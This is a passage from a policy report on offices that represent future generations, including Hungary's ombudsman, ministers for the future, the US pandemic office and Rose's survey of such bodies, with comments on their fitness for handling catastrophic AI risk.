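The ombudsman's main work was to investigate complaints. For example, if a resident reported that a factory was illegally discharging chemicals into a river, the ombudsman could investigate, then call on the company to stop and on the environmental authority to act. If the response did not satisfy him, he could ask a court to ban the discharge and to order the company to prevent further damage and restore the river to its earlier condition.

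The Hungarian ombudsman's powers, unlike the Welsh commissioner's, reached private companies, which makes the Hungarian model attractive for AI. But the ombudsman could act only against someone who was endangering or damaging the environment illegally. Environmental law already limited what a factory could put into a river. A similar ombudsman for AI would have nothing to enforce if no law forbids a company to train or release a dangerous model.

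Krajnyák says that the ombudsman seldom used his powers to stop polluters or sue them. The reason Krajnyák gives is that taking polluters to court was partly the job of the environmental authorities, and doing their work would have made the ombudsman less independent of the government he was supposed to watch. Jones and colleagues, who go into less detail on the law, report over 200 substantive cases a year and write that investigations often led to legal action. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the 200 cases were mostly investigations that never reached a court.

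Complaints also shaped what the office focused on. Jones and colleagues think it spent a great deal of its resources on them. People complain about a smell, a felled wood or a polluted well, but they have no reason to complain about a catastrophe that has not happened. An office that relies on complaints will therefore rarely hear about one.

### The merger and what was left

Fidesz, a right-wing party, came to power in 2010 and wrote a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, which took effect on 1 January 2012. It replaced the system of separate ombudsmen with one Commissioner for Fundamental Rights and two deputies, one for future generations and one for national minorities. According to Krajnyák's account of the law, the new commissioner took over from the ombudsmen for civil rights, minorities and future generations, but not from the one for data protection. Jones and colleagues write,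 less precisely, that four commissioners became one.

The official notes to the new constitution did not explain why such a large change was necessary. Krajnyák finds a justification in the legal literature, where supporters of a single office argued that several ombudsmen would interpret rights differently and come into conflict. Fülöp replied that environmental cases involve so many fields, from transport to energy policy, that an ombudsman inside a hierarchy could not analyse them properly. Minutes of a committee of Hungary's parliament, the Országgyűlés, record serious arguments about the change in the committee, the press and the profession. By then both laws had passed, and the speaker regarded the debate as closed.

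Fülöp's case against the merger shows how little an ombudsman's legal powers can do to protect his office. He had the right to bring laws before the Constitutional Court, so he asked it to review the abolition of the old system. Before the court ruled, the new system took effect and the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights became his legal successor. The new commissioner did not want to continue a case against the reform that had created his post, so the court rejected the motion.

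Fülöp had more success with the text of the constitution. He had proposed that it mention future generations, and it now does so several times. Article P requires the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources and cultural treasures for them. The same majority that took away the ombudsman's independence gave future generations a firmer place in the constitution than ever before. Hungarian judges later relied on this text, though critics could reasonably say that the majority gave up little by adding it.

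The deputy inherited the ombudsman's subject but only some of his powers, as the comparison below, based on Krajnyák, shows.

| Task | Ombudsman until the end of 2011 | Deputy since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping environmental damage | Could call on a polluter to stop, then go to court | No such power |
| Investigations | Opened his own | Can propose one to the Commissioner and take part |
| Constitutional Court | Could bring a case himself | Can propose that the Commissioner bring one |
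| Plans that affect future generations' quality of life | Gave his own opinion | The Commissioner gives the opinion |
| New laws | Could propose them | Can propose them |
| Warnings | Could issue recommendations and reports | Can warn institutions and the public directly |

The deputy also depends on the Commissioner for his job. In his letter of nomination, Kozma (2022), then the Commissioner, proposed Gyula Bándi to parliament for a second term and noted that a deputy may be re-elected once. The Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary reported that Bándi received 163 votes, 30 more than the constitution's required two-thirds majority of the 199 members. His term runs until December 2028, and he cannot serve another.

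Krajnyák sees the change more favourably than Jones and colleagues, who emphasise the large budget cuts that came with it. She points out that a 2013 amendment gave the deputies more tasks, and that they later gained staff and appeared more often in the media. These changes improved on the 2012 arrangements but did not restore the power to stop a polluter.

### How a deputy without those powers still won cases

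Bándi's most visible successes have come through the Constitutional Court, although he cannot bring a case there himself. In one case, he prepared legal arguments against a rule that would have allowed people to drill and use groundwater wells without limit. The President of Hungary, who could bring a case, cited those arguments in his petition. Environmental groups and the Hungarian Academy of Sciences also supported the challenge.

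In 2018 the court found the rule unconstitutional. Groundwater is state property and part of the "common heritage of the nation" that Article P protects, and the judges held that the state may not lower the level of environmental protection it has already reached. According to Krajnyák, they also made the precautionary principle a constitutional test for the benefit of future generations. Under this principle, a government should guard against serious harm before it has full proof. The court quoted Bándi's arguments in its decision.

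This part of the Hungarian record may be the most useful for AI, where waiting for proof could mean acting too late. However, the court applied the principle to water, and Article P covers natural resources and cultural treasures. A court would have to read the article very broadly to apply it to the release of an AI model.

In a later case, the Alkotmánybíróság (2025), as the Constitutional Court is called in Hungarian, held that one provision of the country's 2020 climate act violated the principles of justice between generations, precaution and prevention. Three judges dissented. According to its summary of the case, the court had asked for professional opinions from the deputy, the Academy and all of Hungary's national parks, so it is unclear how much the deputy's opinion affected the decision. The case has a file number from 2021, so the decision took about four years, long enough for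 developers to release several generations of AI models.

Both cases show that an office without the power to stop decisions can still influence them, as long as someone who has that power wants its advice. In the wells case, Bándi needed a president who was willing to go to the court, which the old ombudsman could have done on his own.

### Whether the 2026 election changed the post

Hungary's new government has the votes to restore the old office. According to eucrim's rule-of-law review *Hungary* (2026), Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz in April 2026, winning 141 of the 199 seats. That is eight more than the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution.

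Parliament passed a first amendment in July. CMS's *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a transitional measure before an entirely new constitution. In the amendment's text, the Országgyűlés' *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhetedik módosítása* (2026), members declared that the new constitution would rest on popular sovereignty, the separation of powers, the rule of law and fundamental rights. The list doesn't include future generations, but it is too general to indicate much about what will happen to one deputy's post. As of August, the government had apparently left the post as it was.

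In *Fenntartható Magyarország* ("Sustainable Hungary", 2026), a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences (MTA) argued that the ombudsman's post has too little formal weight for the problems it deals with. The committee wants him to have powers of his own again, either in a separate office or within the present one. He would have more say over new laws and large investments, the power to join official proceedings, mainly at the appeal stage, and a more secure budget with his own research staff. Bándi sits on the committee, so he is partly asking for more power for his own office, though he also knows better than most people what he cannot do now.

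The government has already met another of the committee's demands by creating a separate environment ministry, though not necessarily because of the committee's report. The environmental federation MTVSZ complained in an open letter to Magyar that responsibility for climate policy is still split, because the economy and energy ministry has many of the tools for cutting emissions. The new ministry may make a strong ombudsman seem less necessary to the government, although a cabinet minister cannot criticise the government as freely as an ombudsman can.

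A restored office would still be vulnerable to the next large majority. Portfolio's *Valódi függetlenséget ígér a Tisza-kormány a közjogi intézményeknek* (2026), an analysis in a Hungarian business newspaper, points out that under the government's reforms a two-thirds vote in parliament often still decides who runs public institutions. This rule forces parties to compromise unless one of them holds two thirds of the seats, in which case it can fill the posts alone.

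### Did too much power end them?

In Israel, the evidence for this explanation is what members of parliament said about the office. They complained of interference, and the commissioner could interfere by delaying decisions. He rarely used this power formally, but that is weak evidence against their complaint, because a chair who changed a bill to avoid a delay would still have been influenced by the power. However, the complaint about moral judgement would also apply to a purely advisory office, so removing the right to delay might not have saved the commission.

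Jones and colleagues infer a similar motive in Hungary. They think the ombudsman's interventions against government and private interests probably created political pressure to weaken him. This is plausible, but it doesn't distinguish parliament's decision to merge the ombudsmen from its decision to drop the power to stop polluters instead of passing it on to the new Commissioner. Parliament could have made either decision without the other.

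The change of government explains the timing and breadth of the merger better than anything Fülöp did. The new government was rewriting the whole constitution and preferred a single ombudsman, so it would have ended his independence even if he had only written reports. Hostility to a powerful environmental ombudsman is a poor explanation, because the ombudsmen for civil rights and minorities also lost their separate offices, and they had no power to order polluters to stop.

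The merger does not explain why the ombudsman lost the power to stop polluters, since the offices could have been merged without removing it. Resentment of the ombudsman's power is a better explanation, and so is Krajnyák's more innocent one, that stopping polluters was really a job for the environmental authorities. The budget cuts do not show which is right, because a government may cut a budget to save money or to weaken an office.

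A change of government is a weaker explanation for the abolition in Israel. The commission survived the 2003 parliamentary election, the first after its creation, and the recorded complaints are about the commission itself. Many of the members who abolished it had never voted for it, though, because Israel had held two elections since its creation.

Jones and colleagues also suggest that the Hungarian office lacked public support, even though it dealt with people who complained. The evidence for this is thin. The office had enough support to cause an argument in parliament and the press, but a party with a large majority could ignore that support, so it is unclear whether a more popular ombudsman would have survived. Support from all parties at the start did not protect the office, which lost its independence within one term.

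The Israeli and Hungarian offices were both strong and both ended early, but two cases cannot show that power shortens an office's life. The comparison also needs weak offices, and one of these, Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, closed in 2011 although it could do little more than advise. A later section examines a larger sample, which gives a better idea of how often such bodies survive.

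The two cases show that rules against dismissal protect an office-holder better than the office itself. Neither parliament had to prove misconduct or dismiss anyone. The Knesset waited until Shoham's five-year term ended, and Hungary's parliament abolished Fülöp's post about two years before his six-year term ended.

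## Future-oriented posts inside the executive

The offices in Wales, Israel and Hungary worked outside the government, so they often saw a policy only after ministers had committed to it. An executive office can give advice earlier, but the people it advises decide whether it continues to exist. Sweden and the United Arab Emirates have had ministers for the future, and Singapore has a unit in the prime minister's office. The United States created a White House office for pandemics, which comes closest to an executive office for catastrophic risk.

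### What a seat inside government gives and costs

In most parliamentary systems, a minister needs colleagues' agreement before announcing a major policy. Officials circulate a cabinet paper, other departments comment on it, and ministers settle any remaining disputes. Suppose an energy minister wants AI agents to run part of the electricity grid. A minister for the future would see the draft paper. She could ask her civil servants what would happen if the agents failed or an attacker took them over, and withhold her agreement until the plan included a manual override. A commissioner outside the government might first hear of the plan when the energy minister announced it, and by then any change would require the minister to back down in public.

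A drawback of putting the post inside the executive is collective responsibility, the convention that ministers may argue in private but must defend the result in public or resign. If the minister for the future loses the argument about the grid, she cannot warn the public and keep her job. The prime minister can also dismiss her without giving a reason, a risk that Israel's commissioner did not face. Even a minister who has displeased nobody may have to move in a reshuffle. Since prime ministers usually create such posts by their own decision, they can abolish them in the same way.

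Insiders are also hard to judge, because the public never hears about a dangerous proposal that a minister gets withdrawn in draft. When an outside commissioner wins an argument, a letter or report usually records it.

*Protecting the interests of future generations* (Anderson, 2018) considers where a British advisory body on the subject should send its advice. It suggests that the Prime Minister might be best, with a "Cabinet Minister for the Future" as the alternative. It also recommends a House of Lords committee, so Anderson evidently didn't want to rely on ministers alone.

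### Singapore's unit in the Prime Minister's Office

Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has been part of the Prime Minister's Office since 2009, originally within its Strategic Policy Office. It teaches civil servants and runs projects with other departments, but it cannot intervene in legislation or penalise a department that ignores it.

The teaching centres on a toolkit called Scenario Planning Plus. In ordinary scenario planning, officials write several accounts of how the future might go and test a policy against each. According to Jones and colleagues, the centre added ideas from chaos theory about complex systems and from psychology about biases in how people think about the future. It has taught the method in "Futurecraft" workshops for serving officials and for trainees at the Civil Service College. The additions matter for rare disasters, because a forecast that extrapolates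 from past trends leaves out anything that has never happened.

The centre's best-documented AI-related work is a joint project with the manpower minister on how automation would affect Singapore's workforce, rather than on catastrophic risk. Jones and colleagues think the centre's toolkit suits low-probability, high-impact events, including existential risks, but that is weaker evidence that the centre works on such risks than a study of one would be.

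Jones and colleagues also see a danger in the centre's position, because politicians could influence what it studies or close it if it upset powerful people. They consider this unlikely because Singapore's government has valued scenario planning since the 1980s and the head of the civil service has praised the centre warmly in introductions to its annual report. That praise could also mean that the centre avoids giving the government bad news. Jones and colleagues give no example of a policy that the government dropped because of the centre's advice, though such a case might well have stayed secret.

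### Ministers for the future in Sweden and the Emirates

When Stefan Löfven formed Sweden's government in October 2014, he appointed Kristina Persson as minister for strategic development and Nordic cooperation, and she soon became known as the minister for the future. She worked from the Prime Minister's Office and had no department of her own. Her task was to get other ministers to look beyond the next election.

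She set up three groups, one on the future of work, one on the green transition and competitiveness, and one on global cooperation. The first covered digital technology and automation, so Sweden, like Singapore, approached AI mainly as something that changes jobs. Loss of control and AI-assisted weapons were not among the three themes.

Löfven dropped Persson in a reshuffle in May 2016, less than 20 months after appointing her, and named no new minister for the future. The foreign minister, Margot Wallström, took over Nordic cooperation. That role had to be reassigned because each Nordic government has a minister for Nordic cooperation who meets the others regularly, but nothing similar required Löfven to reassign responsibility for the future.

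Sweden is clearer evidence that posts inside the executive are insecure than Hungary is for posts outside it. In Hungary, a new government with a huge majority was rewriting the constitution, whereas in Sweden the prime minister who had created the post ended it himself, with no election in between. Twenty months is too short a time to judge Persson's advice about the coming decades, but by then the prime minister had lost interest in having a separate minister for that work.

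The United Arab Emirates has had a cabinet post for the future for longer. In February 2016 it turned its Ministry of Cabinet Affairs into the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Future, under Mohammad Al Gergawi. Combining the two roles had an advantage, because a ministry that prepares cabinet business sees proposals before the cabinet decides on them. A 2020 reorganisation gave responsibility for the future to Ohood Al Roumi, as minister of state for government development and the future. By then the country also had a separate minister for AI, a post that a later section covers.

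The Emirati posts have focused mainly on preparing the state for new technology and adopting it sooner than other countries. The national AI strategy aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031. A minister with that brief might notice a danger, but her government will judge her by how much technology it adopts. The survival of these posts is also little evidence of whether similar posts would last in a democracy, since Emirati voters cannot replace the government.

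### Britain's adviser with no law behind it

The UK's Sustainable Development Commission was further from ministers, as an arm's-length adviser. It checked departments' plans for sustainable development and responded to government consultations, often disagreeing with government policy. Its work was relevant to future generations, although its explicit mandate did not include them. Anderson notes that it concentrated on policy rather than individual cases, so it avoided the flood of complaints that occupied Hungary's ombudsman.

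In 2009 the commission also published a report that a minister with a growth target could hardly have endorsed. In *Prosperity without Growth?*, its economics commissioner, Tim Jackson, asked whether rich countries should keep pursuing economic growth.

In July 2010, two months after a change of government, environment secretary Caroline Spelman announced that her department would stop funding the commission. It closed the following March. No statute had created the commission, so closing it did not require an act of parliament.

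Jones and colleagues call the motives for closing the commission unclear but think its criticism of government probably played a part. Spelman said instead that she wanted to lead on the subject herself rather than leave it to an outside body. The government was also closing many other public bodies to save money, including some that had caused it little trouble. As in Hungary, the breadth of the reform makes it less likely that one office's behaviour explains the closure, though the reform may also have given ministers a convenient chance to remove a critic.

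Jones and colleagues also suggest that the commission's lack of legal independence may have limited what it felt able to say, but its record of open disagreement makes that doubtful. The lack of a statute seems to have affected its survival much more than its willingness to speak openly.

People drew two opposite lessons from the closure. In 2011 the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee recommended a new cabinet minister for sustainable development to do the work from inside the government, but the government did not create the post. Welsh politicians concluded that the commission had been fragile because it was "a purely administrative structure, not backed by legislation", and they wrote their own commissioner into law.

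The commission left no work on AI risk to assess. It closed before most governments treated AI as a serious policy subject.

### The EU's commissioner for intergenerational fairness

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had a member responsible for intergenerational fairness since 2024. Glenn Micallef holds the post and is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. His tasks include a strategy to make sure that policy and law respect the interests of present and future generations (official profile, *Glenn Micallef*, European Commission). His letter of appointment also included an AI strategy for the cultural sector, according to *Youngest EU Commissioner Glenn Micallef Tasked with Reshaping Cultural Agenda* (Tsimitakis, 2024).

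As an insider, Micallef can object to a colleague's proposal before it becomes official policy, because commissioners take decisions together. But the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, chose his portfolio and can require him to resign, and a later president could decide not to assign the subject to anyone.

The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (March 2026) promises training in long-term thinking for national officials and more use of foresight in EU policymaking. The Commission will also keep applying its "Youth Check", which examines how major new initiatives could affect young people, and will report on progress in early 2028. None of these commitments is binding. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, which campaigns on the subject, points out in *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) that the EU already had foresight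 and impact assessments, and that these have had limited practical influence. The Good Lobby (2026), another campaign group, also found the strategy short of concrete action.

In the strategy, the Commission wants broad access to digital infrastructure, training for all ages and "human-centered" use of AI. It will ask its ethics advisers for recommendations on AI and fair digital futures, and it is supporting an AI-enabled tool for analysing the long-term effects of policies. In a footnote, the Commission notes that a citizens' panel it consulted wanted limits on the use of AI to ensure ethical standards and reduce potential risks. The strategy contains nothing on loss of control or AI-assisted weapons.

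The Commission warned that congestion in space creates growing risks to satellites and security, and estimated that inaction on climate would cost the EU at least 7% of its GDP by the end of the century. But its passage on AI opens with the "clear opportunities" that AI offers Europe. This may be partly because the EU already has an AI Act, which the Commission cites as ensuring that AI systems are safe, and because other commissioners handle AI regulation. Still, unlike Wales, the EU cannot cite a lack of powers. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations lists the regulation of digital technologies among the fields in which the EU has significant powers.

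The strategy also supports economic growth. The Commission writes that fairness between generations depends on Europe staying competitive and innovative, because future people will inherit the economy. It adds that growth must not use up the resources they will need. This condition is reasonable, but it covers only natural resources and leaves out catastrophe. An official who wanted to speed up the release of a risky AI system could cite the strategy in support and would find no passage in it against doing so.

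In October 2026 Micallef launched a pledge that local and regional bodies, among others, can sign. The Brussels Times' *EU launches new pledge to address intergenerational fairness, future inequality* (2026) lists better access to sport among the Commission's examples of what signatories might do. An Intergenerational Fairness Index came out alongside the pledge. The index tracks whether policies are fair today and in the future, according to the Joint Research Centre's *New JRC tool tracks European policies for the well-being of future generations* (2026), an announcement by the Commission's own scientific service. The same month, the European Economic and Social Committee's *Measuring and embedding intergenerational fairness in EU policymaking* (2026) reported an opinion in which the advisory body called for fairness to become a measurable principle in every EU policy.

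An index of this kind works well for pensions, housing and debt, which change slowly and are recorded in statistics, but poorly for catastrophic AI risk, because its scores can stay good until the day a disaster happens. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations raises a different objection, that the index cannot be used to judge the EU's own policies because national governments control education, pensions and much of social policy.

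The citizens' panel had asked for a stronger body, an independent Council for Intergenerational Fairness with two chambers, but the Commission left it out of the strategy. An independent council could have criticised the Commission in public, which Micallef can hardly do while he is a member.

### The American pandemic office

In December 2022, after failures in the response to the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. It has the best legal position of any office described here. The U.S. Code places it in the Executive Office of the President and makes its director the president's principal adviser on pandemics. The director also sits on the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions.

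The mandate covers pandemics and "other biological threats" that may affect national security. It does not mention AI, and it refers to emerging technologies only as tools for improving preparedness. But a pathogen designed with the help of AI would still be a biological threat, so the office could have worked on one important kind of catastrophic AI risk without a change in the law. Loss of control over AI would have stayed outside its mandate unless it led to a biological attack.

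Congress gave the director many duties but limited powers. The director coordinates the work of federal departments, leads a working group that includes the Department of Defense and the president's budget office, and must try to ensure that the lessons of past exercises and outbreaks are applied. Departments are "authorized", but not required, to give the director information. The director can borrow a department's staff only if its head agrees. The director also consults the budget office and works with officials on problems that the president's budget might address, but cannot block a department's spending plan or demand a larger one.

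Under President Biden, the office did what Congress had intended. Goodman, who reported on it for CNN in March 2025, described regular meetings at which agencies shared their plans for bird flu and other threats. The staff spent much of their time on a playbook for responding to outbreaks. Goodman put the staff at about 20, while NOTUS's July 2026 report, *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, gives a peak of 15 in 2024. Both figures are below the legal maximum of 25. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* counts as many as 30 people working on biological security across the whole White House at the end of Biden's term.

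#### An office with nobody in it

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and did not restaff the office. By March it was down to one employee, and according to Goodman it was unclear whom that person reported to. By midyear the office had no staff.

Accounts differ on whether the office had a leader in those months. NOTUS reports that the administration appointed Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, to lead it. Think Global Health says that he was never appointed, despite reports in several news outlets, and that he ran a separate biosecurity team at the National Security Council. Its account is more specific and explains how the confusion arose. Both outlets say that Parker resigned, after which the White House had no senior official for pandemics.

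The office stayed empty for about a year. In early July 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in Congo and several outbreaks in the United States, the administration put Sara Brenner in charge of it, on loan from the health department. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists her as director. She had no staff, and a former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office as "an army of one". CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints 'MAHA mom' to top FDA post* reports that the health secretary made Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration in December, so it is unclear who, if anyone, runs the pandemic office now.

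A White House spokesperson defended the arrangement, telling NOTUS that three of the president's policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. The Atlantic Council partly accepts the case for a merger, because a separate office had divided pandemic work from the rest of the country's defence against biological threats. But the administration cut the staff as well as the office, and at times no White House official worked exclusively on biosecurity.

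It is difficult to show what harm the vacancy caused. The best example concerns research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2025 Trump ordered a pause in such research and gave the White House science office up to 180 days to issue new rules. More than a year later the rules had not appeared, and a former official blamed turnover among the people responsible. The officials who spoke to NOTUS had served in government health jobs, and some had an interest in defending their old work, but the evidence for the missed deadline does not depend on their accounts. The pandemic office might have missed the deadline too, though it had helped finish rules on biological threats under Biden.

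#### What the law did not require

Trump could leave the director's post empty without asking Congress. The U.S. Code provides that the president appoints the director but sets no deadline. It says the director "may" hire up to 25 people but sets no minimum, and it names no other official to take over the duties during a vacancy. A president who leaves the post empty therefore gets most of the effect of abolishing the office without a vote or a public debate.

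For example, the director must report to two committees of Congress every two years on biological threats and the government's readiness for them. Counting from the date in the law, the second report was due at the end of June 2026, days before Brenner's appointment, when the office had nobody to write it. A missing report can at least alert Congress, and the committees could then hold a hearing or attach conditions to other spending. But they don't have to, and a majority from the president's own party may prefer not to embarrass him.

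The statute let the administration revive the office with a single appointment, and a future president could rebuild it without waiting for Congress. It also gave critics a standard to appeal to, so Think Global Health could accuse the White House of dismantling something Congress had required. But the law couldn't preserve the routine of meetings or the staff's knowledge of whom to call in each department. The playbook survived because somebody moved it to the National Security Council, although former officials disagreed about how much it was being used, or did not know.

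The revival came when several outbreaks were already under way. That is late for a pandemic, and it could be too late if attackers were using an AI system against hospitals or power stations, because software can spread in hours.

### Law, closeness and money

The six cases differ most in their legal basis and least in their control over money.

| Office | Legal basis | Closeness to the head of government | Control over money | Outcome |
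|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: Centre for Strategic Futures | Administrative unit | In the Prime Minister's Office | Can pay consultants; none over departments | Active since 2009 |
| Sweden: minister for the future | Prime minister's appointment | In the Prime Minister's Office | No department of her own | Dropped in 2016 |
| UK: Sustainable Development Commission | No statute | Arm's-length adviser | Depended on departments for its funding | Closed in 2011 |
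| UAE: ministers for the future | Cabinet appointments | In the cabinet; joined to cabinet affairs until 2020 | No general control over other ministries' spending | Moved to another minister in 2020 |
| EU: commissioner for intergenerational fairness | Portfolio chosen by the Commission's president | One commissioner among 27 | No control over AI spending | In office until 2029 |
| US: pandemic office | Act of Congress | In the White House, with a seat on the National Security Council | Consults the budget office | Empty from mid-2025; one official from July 2026 |

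A dedicated statute has protected these offices less than the Welsh politicians had hoped when they saw the British commission close. The pandemic office had a detailed statute and still lost all its staff, while Singapore's centre has lasted for 17 years as an ordinary part of the prime minister's staff. It lasted because successive prime ministers, all from one party, wanted such a unit. A statute helps most when the head of government is indifferent or mildly hostile, because it makes closure slower and more visible. To do that, it needs to specify which posts must be filled and by when.

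A post close to the head of government gains influence, but that leader can withdraw it. Persson and the pandemic office both had better access than the British commission, and each lost it through one leader's decision. The commission said in public what an insider could not have said. But it lacked a minister's access and had no basis in statute, so ministers who disliked its advice or its cost had little reason to keep it.

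None of the six could hold up another department's spending. Many safeguards against AI risk cost money, from hiring people who can test models to keeping hospitals running after a cyberattack. A minister for the future can ask for these things in cabinet, but the finance minister decides what the government can afford. Anderson therefore wanted longer time horizons in the British Treasury's *Green Book*, the manual that officials use to compare spending options. A change to the manual would affect every department's proposals, whether or not a minister for the future was involved.

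A government could try to get both access and independence by dividing the work. A minister inside would read the cabinet papers and argue in private, while an outside body with its own statute would publish its assessment whatever the cabinet decided. If the minister lost the private argument, the outside body's warning would still be public. The EU's citizens had asked for roughly this arrangement, with a council in addition to the commissioner. However, each body might leave the hard questions to the other, and the pandemic office's separation from the rest of biodefence suggests that this risk is real.

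## Budgets, appointments and survival across many offices

The best-known offices closed or survived for reasons particular to their countries. Finding out whether power generally shortens an office's life requires a larger sample, including the weak and obscure bodies that few people study. Rose provides one in his survey of 25 bodies, which he calls "proxies" because they stand in for people who cannot speak for themselves.

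### What 25 bodies are allowed to do

Rose searched 84 countries and territories but could use only sources in English, French or German, which may be one reason most of his cases are European. The first four bodies date from 1993, the year after the United Nations' environment summit in Rio. The 16 bodies still operating in 2022 had lasted 19 years on average, compared with nine for those that had closed.

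He scored each body on its formal capacity to influence decisions, meaning what its rules allow rather than what it achieves in practice. A body gets one point for each of the five stages of policymaking it can take part in, from setting the agenda to evaluating the results, one for each of the three branches of government it has access to, and one for each of nine instruments, such as giving advice, auditing or going to court. It gets an extra point if it has a "hard" instrument, one that the recipient cannot ignore. Its legal basis can earn up to three more, with all three going to bodies established in the constitution. The maximum score is 21.

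The average was 9.4. All 25 bodies could give advice, but only Israel's commissioner had a role when parliament adopted laws, and only Hungary's ombudsman could go to court. Fifteen had no basis in an act of parliament.

Rose also sorted the bodies by type of member. Nine were independent guardians, whose members are chosen for their expertise and usually hold no other political office. Six were internal bodies made up of politicians or officials, and ten were councils that bring together employers, unions, environmental groups and others. The guardians had the highest average score, 11 points, but also the highest closure rate. Five of the nine had closed by 2022, compared with two of the six internal bodies and two of the ten councils.

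The sample as a whole does not show this apparent trade-off between power and survival. In Rose's coding sheet, the bodies that closed and those that survived both average 9.4 points. The pattern is more complicated when the bodies are grouped by score.

| Score out of 21 | Bodies | Still existing in 2022 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 3 | 0 | France: Council for the Rights of Future Generations |
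| 7–8 | 7 | 6 | Finland: Committee for the Future |
| 9–10 | 9 | 6 | UK: Sustainable Development Commission (closed) |
| 11–13 | 4 | 4 | Wales: commissioner; Hungary: deputy commissioner |
| 15–19 | 2 | 0 | Israel: commissioner; Hungary: ombudsman |

Rose concludes that the weakest and strongest offices both "live dangerously". His evidence about the weakest is thinner than he suggests. He writes that the four weakest bodies all closed, but the fourth, a Swiss committee, scored seven points, the same as four bodies that survived. One of the other three was an interim Welsh commissioner who was replaced by the present, much stronger one, so this was not an ordinary case of an office closing because it was weak.

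The score also combines features that may have opposite effects on survival. An act of parliament should make an office harder to close, while a power to block decisions gives politicians a reason to close it, yet both raise the score. The legal basis made only a small difference to survival in this sample. Seven of the ten bodies with an act of parliament or a place in the constitution survived, compared with nine of the 15 that had neither.

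### Whether strong guardians can be created and can last

To test two objections, Rose (2024) examined the guardians more closely in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, leaving out the interim Welsh commissioner. The first, which the philosophers Michael Kates and Karsten Jensen made in 2015, is that a short-sighted democracy will not create a strong guardian, because the politicians who would have to vote for it are the ones it would restrain. Kates called this the "bootstrap objection". The second, Rose's "inverted" version, is that a strong guardian may be created but will not last.

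He calls a guardian strong if it is backed by an act of parliament and has a hard instrument. Only the Israeli, Hungarian and Welsh offices qualify, not counting Hungary's later deputy. To assess the first objection, he checked five conditions that should make politicians more willing to create such an office: few governing parties, institutions that are easy to change, fast growth, low unemployment, and voters who care about values such as altruism and the environment. Wales met four of the conditions, Hungary one and Israel none. Strong guardians can therefore emerge even where few or none of these conditions hold, although nobody knows how many attempts have failed. Hungary's parliament rejected two proposals before it passed a third.

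On the second objection, one of the three strong offices survives, and so do three of the five weak ones. This is very weak evidence because there are so few cases. If strength made no difference to survival, strong offices would do at least this badly half the time, since 35 of the 70 ways to pick four survivors from eight offices include at most one strong office.

Rose concludes that guardians of medium strength survive best. The four survivors score between 9 and 13, and the four that closed scored 19, 15, 9 and 6. This fits the eight cases well, but Rose notes that all four closures happened around the time of a change of government. The survivors with the highest scores, in Hungary and Wales, had not been through one when he counted them. Hungary's deputy took office in 2012, and the party that created the post stayed in power until 2026. Labour led the Welsh Government from the commissioner's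 first day until May 2026.

Canada's Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development, with 11 points, is better evidence. The post dates from the mid-1990s and has outlasted two changes of governing party, even though the commissioner audits government departments. The timing of the closures is weak evidence in any case, because every date is within two years of an election in a country that holds one every four years.

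### Finland, Belgium and Germany

Finland's Committee for the Future scores only seven points but has lasted 33 years. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann 2026), an atlas of such institutions for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, traces the committee to the economic crisis that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. Parliament had asked the government for a report on the country's future and in 1993 set up a temporary committee to write a reply. A cross-party majority made the committee permanent in 2000. It has 17 members, all ordinary members of parliament, and four permanent staff.

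The government now submits a Report on the Future once in each parliamentary term, and the committee drafts parliament's response. The draft can include resolutions, which formally bind the government if the full parliament passes them. The government then reports every year on what it has done about them. The committee has no authority over ministers itself, but it can influence them through these resolutions. Rose leaves this out of the scoring, crediting the committee only with outreach, advice and recommendations.

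The committee also assesses technology and has published reports on genetic engineering, humanoid robots and AI. Rose and Hoffmann write that experts think well of its reports but few people read them, and that its influence on legislation is indirect and weak. It works by consensus, which is probably why it seldom proposes resolutions that challenge the government. Two long-serving members later became prime minister, and they may have done more than the reports to spread the committee's way of thinking.

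The committee may have survived partly because it rarely opposes anyone. Its members also have a stake in it, and only their own parliament can abolish it. Its caution is a problem for AI, and so is the timetable, because parliament responds late in the term, when the government has little time left to act.

Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development is harder to reconcile with a trade-off between hard powers and survival. Since 1997 the federal government has had to give reasons when it rejects the council's recommendations, which gives the council a hard instrument. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a report by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, describes the Welsh commissioner as the only office still operating with hard powers, but Rose counts the Belgian council too. Half of the council's 24 voting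 members come from employers' associations and unions, and Rose thinks that support from different parts of society may help such councils to last. A council on AI with the same membership would risk industry capture, because technology firms would have a say in the warnings about their own products.

Germany's parliamentary advisory council on sustainable development has survived since 2004, although parliament sets its purpose anew each term. A count of surviving bodies would miss how that purpose has changed. According to Dirth and Kormann da Silva (2022), in *Building Our Common Future*, the council used to judge the government's progress partly by fairness between generations, but after 2015 it used the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals instead.

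### Four ways to tame an office

A government can use appointments, budget cuts, mergers or vacancies to tame an office without an open fight over its existence.

In Wales, ministers choose the commissioner, approve the number and pay of the staff, and can dismiss a commissioner who is unfit or unwilling to do the job. Several experts interviewed by Averchenkova and colleagues suggested reforms, including letting parliament choose the commissioner. Ministers could use their powers to silence the office, but there is little sign that they have. As commissioner, Howe argued against the £1.4 billion M4 relief road, and the First Minister acknowledged that the Act had been instrumental in his decision to drop the project.

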